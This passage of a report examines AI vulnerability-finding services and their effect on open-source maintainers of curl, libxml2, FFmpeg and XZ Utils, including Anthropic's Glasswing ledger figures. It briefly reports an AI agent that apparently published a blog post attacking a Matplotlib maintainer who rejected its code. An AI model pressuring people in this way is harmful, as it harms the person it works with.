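Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it did notably better than earlier tools. But he also pointed out that those tools had an easier job because they searched curl first. AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Others in the security industry objected that curl is too heavily audited to be a fair test.

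Four months later, on 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner service reported a much worse flaw, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is very unlikely, because it requires a long list of conditions, and that the error would probably cause a crash instead. The team still rated the flaw high severity, the first such rating since October 2023. They confirmed it within hours and cut two weeks from the release cycle to ship the fix.

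The May report had listed no memory errors. If the faulty code was already there, that scan missed it. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic hasn't said which model the scanner uses, so the two results are weak evidence about Mythos. But they do show the risk of ignoring reports from a source that usually gets severity wrong.

### Forty-five more

Because of that find, curl enrolled in OSS Scanner in late October. On 5 November an automated email arrived with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Anthropic rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

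Four days later VulnCheck wrote in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl had confirmed six of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg but could not view the post. The figures are probably an interim count of the same batch, from when Stenberg was still filing the reports a few at a time to spare his colleagues.

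The final count is in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

curl rejected 40 of the 45 as vulnerabilities, a higher share than VulnCheck reported. But 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing. Whether the scanner was right 11% or 91% of the time depends on whether an ordinary bug counts, and Stenberg's own verdict is that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities."

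The rate is low partly because the curl team has become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now classes far-fetched cases as plain bugs more often. Some of the 40 might have received a CVE a year earlier. That doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though, since about 43% of other reports earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, against 80% here.

Many of the 45 came with suggested patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. In the first week of December the scanner sent another 25 low-severity findings. The team already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, and put off all 25 findings until after that release.

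### The price of the word "vulnerability"

Writing code that proves a flaw exists used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting one, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. In the trial on Python packages, generating a report cost about $5.56. Four hours of a maintainer's time at $100 an hour cost $400, about 70 times as much.

AI has made reports longer and therefore slower to read. In its disclosure policy, curl now asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to "lazily paste massive, AI-generated explanations," which moves a few minutes of work back to the sender.

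In September, AISLE gave curl 160 bugs, many with patches, that it had found during its search for vulnerabilities but had already judged not to be vulnerabilities. The curl team fixes whichever it likes, with no deadline. Over about a year, AISLE has also found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other finder, and one of its staff was the fourth most frequent contributor to curl in 2026. Helping curl is good advertising for AISLE's tools, so a little-known volunteer project is unlikely to get the same help.

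Anthropic's 36 ordinary bugs were probably similar to AISLE's 160. But a bug labelled as a vulnerability goes to the front of the queue, and several people have to assess it before anyone can safely treat it as routine. The sender can apply the label with no effort, while the maintainers do most of the work of removing it.

The curl team can't realistically ignore the reports. Stenberg's customers pay for secure releases, and the September flaw was real. The team considered dismissing every low-severity report, but the CVE system allows appeals, and if the team refuses to assign a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, someone else will.

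### Reporting in public

After the week of ten reports a day, the team decided to stop handling most flaws in secret. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that since 26 October 2026, reporters have had to file anything of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Only flaws that look high or critical still go through HackerOne in private. The rule covers nearly all submissions, since over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of them as less than high.

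A maintainer first tags each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment before the team rates it low severity, medium severity or not a vulnerability. The fix goes into the public code as soon as it works. The draft advisory is public too, but the entry reaches the CVE database only on release day.

Under the old procedure, users could install the fix on the day they learned of a flaw, but now attackers can read about the flaw before the fix is released. curl normally releases every eight weeks, so a flaw reported just after one release could be public for nearly two months before the next. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers more time to exploit flaws, so he limits the rule to less serious ones. He thinks people are unlikely to report a serious flaw publicly by mistake, since reporters almost never understate what they have found. This reasoning doesn't cover a flaw whose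 seriousness neither the reporter nor the team recognises, but such a flaw would have been hard to protect under the old rules too.

The embargo was also less useful than it would once have been, because other people are now more likely to find the same bugs. Stenberg says that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic to look, somebody else would probably have found the same 45 problems.

In return, the team hoped for help. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share that work, and Linux distributions can pick up fixes earlier. Reporters filed more than 50 reports in public in the first weeks, which may include Anthropic's 45. By 21 November 2026, Stenberg had merged code from over 200 people that year, a record. He credits the public list of issues with giving newcomers somewhere to start. Many of them use AI too, and he now spends more time reviewing their changes. The project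 had already limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time because some AI-assisted work was poor.

### Whether another project could have done the same triage

Sorting the 45 reports took less than two weeks and depended on people who knew the code very well. Dismissing three of the Mythos findings required knowing that curl's documentation already covered the behaviour. One of the 45 reports urged the team to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who had recently inherited an unfamiliar package might well have merged the change.

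The reports' demonstration code would help less experienced maintainers confirm that something misbehaves, and 41 of the 45 reports were right about that. Maintainers would still have to judge whether the misbehaviour puts anyone at risk. If they believed every label, they would publish 45 advisories instead of five, and thousands of companies would schedule updates they don't need. Maintainers who stopped reading would miss the one report in a long series that matters, as curl would have done in September.

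They would probably also have more flaws to sort through, and more serious ones. Stenberg expects that any project that hasn't yet used AI tools on its code will find a huge number of flaws, because the easy ones are still there. curl had fixed most of its easy ones before Mythos arrived, with help from a company that wanted to demonstrate its tools. curl's maintainers could also publish their backlog and expect volunteers to help, because programmers everywhere know the project. If the maintainers of a package that people install without knowing it exists did the same, most of the people reading the list would be attackers.

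## libxml2, FFmpeg and XZ Utils: volunteers under pressure

curl has a full-time lead developer and customers who pay for his work. Much software that is installed about as widely has neither. libxml2, a library that reads XML files, depended for years on one mostly unpaid man, Nick Wellnhofer, who gave it up in 2025.

### Why libxml2's maintainer stopped keeping flaws secret

XML is a text format for structured data, common in office documents and web feeds. Daniel Veillard released libxml2 in 2000 as part of the GNOME desktop for Linux. Apple later built it into its operating systems, and Google and Microsoft followed. According to Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down*, almost every Linux distribution includes it because many other packages need it.

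Wellnhofer began contributing to libxml2 around 2013 and was doing most of the work a few years later. *Stepping down* (Wellnhofer, 2021) explains that he funded his time with rewards from Google for finding flaws that affected Chrome and for setting up OSS-Fuzz. By 2021 he was finding too few new flaws to earn a minimal income, and he resigned. As in the OSS-Fuzz data, the easy finds had come early, so his income fell as the library improved, while the routine maintenance stayed the same.

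Wellnhofer came back in January 2022 after Google donated $10,000. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) puts the project's total donations by June 2025 at about $11,000. That month Momjian (2025) told fellow PostgreSQL developers about Wellnhofer's situation, and one of them found a donation of $50 a month in the project's accounts.

On 7 May 2025 a researcher at Positive Technologies, a security company, filed three security issues against libxml2. One described a flaw that could crash a program. The researcher asked for a CVE number and the date of the fix, but didn't supply a patch. The maintainer, Wellnhofer, had already fixed about a hundred bugs of this kind and didn't consider them critical. The next day he announced that he would treat security reports like any other bug, publishing them immediately and fixing them when he had time.

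*libxml2 Maintainer Ends Embargoed Vulnerability Reports, Citing Unsustainable Burden* (Gooding, 2025) quotes the maintainer's reasons at length. Security reports took him several hours a week, which he thought no unpaid volunteer could keep up, though he denied that he was burning out. He called most of the secrecy around security issues "just theater" and thought coordinated disclosure mainly served large companies. His one-man company had tried to join OpenSSF and learned that it would first have to pay the Linux Foundation at least $10,000 a year, nearly as much as libxml2 had received in its whole history. He also objected to the highly paid flaw finders at Google's Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers."

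Wellnhofer went further and said companies should stop using libxml2, because it had never been good enough for browsers or operating systems. Brockmeier finds that a little unfair to the companies, since the project's own website used to advertise the library as capable and portable. But he agrees that the companies did little to look after it afterwards.

Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, objected that attackers would exploit many of these bugs if the project published them before fixing them. He also thought the rich companies with a stake in libxml2 should supply maintainers. Wellnhofer hoped that publishing the bugs would push the companies to do so. He said he would gladly train successors, "but there simply aren't any candidates."

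Some companies were already fixing their own copies of libxml2. A commenter on Brockmeier's article compared Apple's published version with the release it was based on, which was three years old, and found 448 kilobytes of differences. Many of the changes looked related to security, and most seemed to come from newer versions of libxml2, but few had any explanation. A volunteer who already had too many reports would not have the patience to sort through them, though an attacker might.

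Mike Hoye responded to Wellnhofer's decision by proposing that projects publish "maintenance terms" stating that access to the code does not include access to the people who maintain it. Under these terms, maintainers would not commit to replying or to meeting disclosure deadlines. This would make it easier for them to refuse work, but someone would still have to fix the flaws.

### libxslt and the new maintainers

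Wellnhofer also gave up libxslt, a sister library that converts XML documents into other formats, and thought it unlikely anyone would ever maintain it again. In June, a message on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) reported that libxslt had no active maintainer and three unfixed security issues. On 11 July, Coopersmith (2025) told the list that two of the three were now public.

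The fix for one of them reached an official release in late November. The release notes, in NewReleases' *gnome-gitlab GNOME/libxslt v1.1.45*, credit Apple's engineers with the fix, name Iván Chavero as the new maintainer, and list a reported flaw that turned out to be a false positive. According to Klose (2026), Ubuntu accepted the release into its next version on 27 March 2026, more than eight months after the fixed flaw became public. Some users may have had the fix sooner, because distributions can add a single patch to an older version.

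In September 2025 Wellnhofer announced on GNOME's forum, in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, that he was leaving libxml2 as well, though he would fix bugs introduced by the latest version until the end of the year. For a time the project's page described it as unmaintained, with known security issues. Chavero (2025) then reported that he and Daniel Garcia Moreno had been maintaining it since 9 December. Garcia Moreno signs his patches with an address at SUSE, a Linux company. Eight months later, in a PHP mailing list discussion, de Beer (2026) offered PHP's developers a replacement for libxml2, saying that nobody maintained it. They corrected him, and one added that a libxml2 maintainer sometimes helped them.

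The new maintainers accept private reports again, but promise only their best effort and set no deadlines. GNOME's *libxml2* page still recommends against using the library on untrusted data, though browsers and most servers do so. It also bans language models from bug reports, patches and comments. The ban should spare the maintainers long machine-written reports, but Google will probably respond to it by sending libxml2 its OSS-Fuzz crash reports without the AI-written patches.

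People are finding more flaws in libxml2. The stack.watch page *Libxml2 Xmlsoft Libxml2* lists 17 CVEs for 2026 as of late November, compared with seven in all of 2025. The count is incomplete, since Debian's *libxml2* page lists at least three others from 2026. It isn't known how many of them AI found.

Eight of the 17 became public on 5 September, four days after a release that fixed them. In *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4*, Sam James of the Gentoo distribution told other distributions about the fixes by copying the release notes, and said he had no further information. Another eight followed on 25 November. Most of these can crash a program that reuses one parser for several documents. Seven are rated medium severity and one low, and Debian still listed all eight as open on 5 December. Debian's current stable edition uses a libxml2 version from 2022, to which its volunteers add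 fixes by hand.

Unlike curl, neither libxml2 nor GNOME could issue its own CVE numbers as of June 2025, so libxml2's maintainers have less control over these counts. Wellnhofer (2022) complained that anybody could request a number for any project without consulting its maintainers. In June 2026 libxml2 got a CVE for a flaw in a command-line tool that its maintainers considered an ordinary bug. The entry mentions their disagreement, but companies' scanners will flag it anyway.

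Garcia Moreno wrote 13 of the 21 commits in GNOME's *libxml2 2.15.3* (2026), the April release. In September he wrote 13 of 38 commits, and nine people contributed for the first time, according to the notes in the Yocto Project's *[AUH] libxml2* (2026). Chavero appears in neither list, though he may well review code. The project seems to be recovering, but it still depends heavily on Garcia Moreno.

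### FFmpeg's quarrel with Google

FFmpeg is a set of programs and libraries that read, convert and play audio and video in almost any format. Media players and video websites rely on it. It has many more contributors than libxml2, most of them volunteers, but each of its hundreds of formats may have only one or two people who understand it.

In 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, discovered a memory error in FFmpeg's code for playing video from *Rebel Assault*, a computer game about thirty years old. *AI vulnerability reporting fails maintainers*, by Roberts, describes the dispute that followed. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw, then asked on X on 31 October whether it was fair for "trillion dollar corporations" to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the bugs. Three days later they said the core issue was that "Google should send patches."

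Google's disclosure rules had added to the pressure. Since July 2025 it had been testing a policy of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the 90-day deadline would expire. The announcement gives no technical details, but anyone, including journalists and customers, can see that the deadline is approaching.

The security researcher Robert Graham called FFmpeg's developers "justifiably upset" but defended the search. He thinks Google is only six months to a year ahead of attackers who will learn the same techniques. In Rescorla's formula, that would put the chance of rediscovery close to 100%, so keeping quiet would protect users only briefly.

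The game's age also matters less than it seems, because FFmpeg usually works out a file's format by inspecting its contents. Somebody could upload a malicious *Rebel Assault* video to any website that processes uploads with a full copy of FFmpeg, and the site would try to decode it. Website owners can avoid this by building FFmpeg without the formats they don't need, but many use the standard version, which includes them.

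Graham has a good case for searching, and it is compatible with the good case FFmpeg's developers make about who should pay for the repair. Google already had an engineer or a model that understood the flaw well enough to report it, and writing the patch would have cost the company very little. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that AI is valuable because it can speed up fixes as well as discovery, though people will have to check the fixes for a while.

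Google had begun sending patches before the quarrel. It announced CodeMender, its patch-writing agent, in October 2025, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Google's claim of 72 security fixes contributed to open-source projects since April. Some OSS-Fuzz reports now come with CodeMender patches, which is close to what FFmpeg asked for and would cover a memory error like the one in the *Rebel Assault* decoder. AISLE and Anthropic have also sent patches to curl with many of their reports.

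But maintainers still have work to do when they receive a patch. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, told Roberts's colleagues that the hard part is working out how to test the code. To check a change to the *Rebel Assault* decoder, for instance, someone has to get sample videos from the game and make sure they still play. Google's staff are no better placed to do that than FFmpeg's volunteers, though they have more time.

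### XZ Utils: the helper who planted a backdoor

XZ Utils compresses files, and its library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin maintained it alone, as a hobby, for more than a decade. His case is strong evidence that attackers can exploit a project's neglect without finding a flaw in its code.

In late 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. The following spring, people unknown to the project began complaining on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand it over to someone else. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for the project, and reminded them that it was an "unpaid hobby project." He added that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Most people who have studied the messages think the complainers were the attacker or accomplices, because they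 disappeared once Jia Tan had gained influence.

By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code and publish releases. He arranged for OSS-Fuzz to send its bug reports about XZ Utils to him. In July he had a feature turned off in Google's fuzzing builds. The backdoor later relied on that feature, so this may have been preparation.

In February 2024 he published version 5.6.0, which contained malicious machine code disguised as test files for the compression library. The script that unpacked this code was only in the archive that Linux distributions download to build the package, not in the public repository where people review changes. Someone who pointed an AI tool at the repository would have seen the test files but not the script.

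The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, whose library loaded liblzma. This transitive dependency brought the malicious code into the login program, where it let anybody with the attacker's secret key run commands on the server without a password.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached only test versions and a few fast-moving distributions, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. Collin took back control and removed the malicious code. Jia Tan's real identity is still unknown.

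This had happened before on a smaller scale. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with millions of downloads that he no longer used, gave it to a stranger who had offered to help. The stranger added a dependency that stole bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program. Soon after Freund's discovery, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned of another attempt, in which unfamiliar people citing unspecified vulnerabilities pressed to become maintainers of a popular package.

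A bug hunter needs the code to contain a flaw, and many small packages may have none worth exploiting. An attacker who takes over a package can add whatever code he likes, so its value to him depends only on who installs it. The drawback used to be that takeover was slow, requiring more than two years in the case of XZ Utils. AI may shorten the process, because an attacker earns a maintainer's trust mostly by sending useful patches, which models can now write. RedMonk's *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill* (2026) describes a cruder campaign that spring, in which one attacker spent six weeks sending hundreds of plausible AI-written code changes from throwaway accounts to projects with a certain misconfiguration.

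Collin's critics wrote their complaints themselves, but pressure on maintainers is also easy to automate. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reports that an AI agent apparently published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its submission. The agent apologised the next day.

Projects like libxml2 survive because strangers offer to take over. Nearly all of these volunteers mean well, but a maintainer who is too tired to review code is also too tired to check their backgrounds.

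### How heavy the load is

Wellnhofer and Collin may be unusual. The best-known figures on how many maintainers are in a similar position come from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to follow secure development practices and now belongs to the software company Sonar. More than 400 maintainers answered its 2024 survey. About 60% were not paid for the work, and about 60% had quit a project or considered quitting. Both shares were similar in its 2023 survey.

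The respondents chose to take part, and people who have already left open source are unlikely to do so, so the survey may understate how many leave. But maintainers who consider quitting may not do it. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need money. RedMonk cites Tidelift's finding that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to carry out important security practices. Money probably helps, but companies may also prefer to pay maintainers who are already careful, and Tidelift itself pays maintainers to carry out these practices.

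In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, those who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low quality or AI-generated, compared with an average of about a quarter for all projects (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers' main worry was burnout, while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality.

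This is only moderate evidence against the idea that small projects suffer most. The figures are people's estimates, and the category lumps good AI-written code together with bad code of any origin. They also cover proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports. A busy maintainer can leave a proposed change unread for a month at little risk, but can't do that with a vulnerability report. The two can also follow different trends, as they did at curl, where false vulnerability reports nearly vanished while poor AI-assisted code was still a problem.

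Contributor counts are also a poor measure of how many people review code. libxml2 has had dozens of contributors over 25 years, but one person still maintained it in 2025. The survey may therefore have counted some thinly maintained projects as large.

Most projects haven't settled how to respond. In the same survey, about a third had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions and a tenth banned them, as libxml2 does. In a CNCF survey (2026), over half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose AI use. Disclosure helps reviewers decide how closely to read a contribution, but they still have to read it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied such policies in *To Ban or not to Ban?* and point out that contributions that take less work to generate do not necessarily take less work to review.

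Figures for vulnerability reports are scarcer. In March 2026 Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Axios that, by his rough estimate, a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. He said each report could take a maintainer two to eight hours. The table combines his numbers with invented team sizes.

| Project | Reports | Hours a week | Hours a week per person |
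|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, five maintainers | 2–3 a week | 4–24 | about 1–5 |
| Popular, one maintainer | 2–3 a week | 4–24 | 4–24 |
| Less popular, one maintainer | 1 a month | about 0.5–2 | about 0.5–2 |

By these numbers, the sole maintainer of a popular project has by far the heaviest load, and Wellnhofer's "several hours each week" falls near the bottom of the range. The maintainer of an obscure package has less to do than a member of the five-person team might. The time per report is one man's estimate, and others put it lower. RedMonk estimates that an expert needs an hour to check whether a typical report is real.

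Robinson's numbers describe the average before AI agents became common. By March, he said, some projects were getting hundreds of reports at once. At two to eight hours each, a hundred reports would take a volunteer with five spare hours a week between nine months and three years to work through. According to Axios, poor AI reports were then going mainly to the most popular projects, but maintainers of smaller ones expected to get them too. Companies can handle large numbers of reports more easily. Screenly, which makes software for digital signs, told RedMonk that it had received 331 reports in less than six months, of which 39 were real vulnerabilities. It built its own sorting tools and spread the reviews over several teams.

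## Project Glasswing: what became of 37,966 AI findings

People who report flaws to open-source projects seldom publish what happens to their reports, but Anthropic has kept a public record since May 2026. It covers the flaws Anthropic's models have found in open-source code, from the first suspected flaws to the released fixes. Anthropic and its critics interpret the record very differently.

### Who searches what

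Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. About fifty partner organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview to search software they build or run. In little more than a month they found over ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't follow these findings because the partners repair their own software without announcing it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the project with its programme for vetted security professionals and sorted users into three tiers of access.

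Alongside its partners, Anthropic searches open-source code with Mythos Preview and its other models. It chooses the projects, and their maintainers don't have to apply. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, which it says underpin much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure. It has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. That could include some obscure packages, since the choice would depend on what Anthropic's engineers install rather than on how well known a package is.

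Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model reports, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms review some of the candidates, starting with those that look most serious. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a report for the maintainers.

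Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers with no independent check. In May, it said it did this at maintainers' request. By November, it described such requests as one of its reasons, so some projects are probably getting unchecked reports they never asked for.

### A record in sealed envelopes

Anthropic can't publish a list of unfixed flaws without helping attackers, but it wants to prove later what it found, so it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the whole string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.

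Anthropic reveals each entry in the public ledger in stages. Before it tells the maintainers, readers see only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, they also see its status and how severe Claude and the outside firm thought the flaw was. The project's name, the type of flaw and usually the full text appear only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding. The hash doesn't prove when the flaw was discovered, because that date comes from Anthropic's own files.

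### From May to November

The table compares totals from 22 May with those Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May totals with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some of the May figures come from Anthropic's update, and the figure of 467 was calculated by subtraction.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
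| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without one | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports the maintainers answered | not given | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

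No later count seems to exist. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited 5,087 reports and 629 patches.

About 28,000 of the candidates, three quarters of the total, had neither been checked by an outside firm nor sent to a maintainer by November. The firms checked at most 4,600 findings between the two dates, or fewer than 900 a month, while the list grew by about 2,800 a month. Even if the models stopped searching, the firms would need nearly three years at that pace to check the rest.

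The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had reached a maintainer. Other people had already reported some of the remaining 4,147, and Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the rest. Reporting them faster might not help, because by May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

### 217 fixes or 629

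Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tracked Glasswing since April. On 9 November he wrote that only 217 of 37,966 findings had been fixed, which looked to him like "a staggering failure." Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on 2 November. Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic's data.

The 629 are reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report or published an advisory. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has Claude search for such patches. A fix counts even if no user has installed it.

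The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", and they seem to include only fixes whose details are already public. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) traced the 202 entries then marked "fixed" to 113 projects, which would have been impossible if the projects' names were still secret. If only public fixes are marked "fixed", a patched flaw whose details are still sealed would count among the 629 while its ledger entry still reads "disclosed".

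The totals support this. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck counted 4,866 more entries that had gone to maintainers. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the dashboard's 5,087. The two records nearly match on how many reports Anthropic sent and differ only on how many led to a fix.

Secrecy explains only part of the gap. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic was to publish a flaw's details about 45 days after the patch. Its dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, so the ledger should have listed around 400 fixes by 2 November, but it listed only 217. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is slow to open its sealed entries, which would fit its habit of updating the ledger in occasional batches, or the dashboard includes fixes that the ledger lacks.

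VulnCheck also emphasized that only 15 fixes were added in the two months to November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so the figure of 15 probably depends more on how fast Anthropic publishes than on how fast maintainers work. VulnCheck has itself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, two of them for flaws that attackers have exploited. Since a CVE entry usually appears along with a fix, 217 is very likely too low.

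The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but most of those candidates had not been reported to maintainers, who therefore could not have fixed them. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reports gives 12%, a better measure of how maintainers are coping. That rate is still low, and it falls within the 5 to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for reports sent in bulk.

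### Deadlines and duplicates

Some of the remaining 88% are unfixed only because they are recent. In September the ledger held about 2,300 reports. If it was complete then, more than half of the November reports were less than 90 days old. All 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were past their 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to that group, about three in five of its reports would still have been unfixed in November. The true share could be slightly lower if Anthropic has since removed some of the 1,596 as duplicates, or much higher, because many of the fixes surely belong to later reports.

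In May, Anthropic reported that high or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Like OSS-Fuzz's quick repair times, this average covers only flaws that were fixed.

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity therefore misread the increase in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November. He took it as confirmation of his earlier warning that the longer Anthropic sits on a flaw, the likelier somebody else is to find and fix it. If an outsider had already reported the bug, the entry would be marked "withdrawn". There were 419 withdrawn entries, but withdrawals also have harmless causes, such as an edit to the text that produces a new hash.

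Garrity's warning may still be right. In September he found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The duplicates also reflect poorly on Anthropic, because many had already gone out as reports, so maintainers spent time reading about the same bug more than once. When Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, its report total fell below October's.

### What "94% valid" leaves out

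The outside firms judged 94.2% of the checked findings to be real. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if others have already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because it needs an attacker whom the project doesn't try to defend against. Garrity found it odd that the rate had risen while so many entries were withdrawn or marked as duplicates, but this definition allows for that.

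The rate also covers only findings that the firms checked, and they checked the most serious-looking ones first, so it is weak evidence about the other 28,000. It excludes the 3,225 findings that maintainers received unchecked, which were 63% of all the findings they received. It depends on the firms' judgement, and maintainers can be much stricter, as curl's were. Anthropic concedes that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of what the programme has achieved.

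The severity ratings raise similar doubts. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic replies, in effect, that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings, and that the firms rated only 57 of the 1,430 findings Claude had called high or critical below high.

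The firms agreed less often in May, when they had confirmed 1,587 serious-looking findings as real but kept only 1,094 of them (69%) at high or critical severity. The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the most severe findings first, so the comparison probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded.

Maintainers know which parts of their code outsiders can reach, so their ratings are probably better informed. They also have some reason to rate low, since a critical rating means an emergency release. The sample is limited because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory. Still, a forty-point gap is too big to be explained by reluctance to give high ratings. A volunteer who sorted her inbox by Claude's ratings would find nearly every report at the top, and about half of those wouldn't belong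 there.

### OSS Scanner sends the reports unchecked

On 8 October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that sends its model's reports to enrolled open-source projects as soon as a scan finishes, without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the review backlog as the reason. The company's models had by then found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had been able to review about 6,000.

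According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), an enrolled project first receives a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for flaws in new code and flaws that earlier scans missed. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a fix. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker could control, how the project rates severity and what kind of patch it would accept. They can pause the reports or leave. An unchecked report has no 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw through its ordinary process.

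Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version had produced in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's usual rules. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. By the dashboard's definition, 99% were valid, although only 88% were good enough to report.

The 45 reports curl received a few weeks later did much worse. But the test left out low-severity findings, which made up nearly all of curl's batch, so it couldn't have predicted what a heavily searched project would receive. The judging differed too, because the testers decided whether each report met Anthropic's rules, while Stenberg's team decided whether curl had a security problem.

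Other maintainers have been happier. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were now as good as human reports and sometimes better. He especially valued reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can verify those at once. OpenSSL has paid engineers to verify them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem, and that whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic seems to agree, since its own *OSS Scanner* (2026) page describes the service as "built for projects that are already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws.

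The admission terms favour the same projects. Anthropic borrows the OSS-Fuzz rule and then looks at a project's age, update frequency, GitHub stars and forks, usage and OpenSSF criticality score. Several of these signals reward activity, which again counts against quiet packages with many dependents. New projects and most forks don't qualify, and neither do abandoned packages, because a core maintainer has to apply.

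Anthropic is right not to send a bundle of 45 unchecked reports to a sole maintainer with a backlog, who is better off without them. But projects that can't enrol will learn of their flaws later than those that do, because they must wait for the outside firms to reach them, and Anthropic may not have scanned some of these projects at all.

### MDASH, or sending fewer reports

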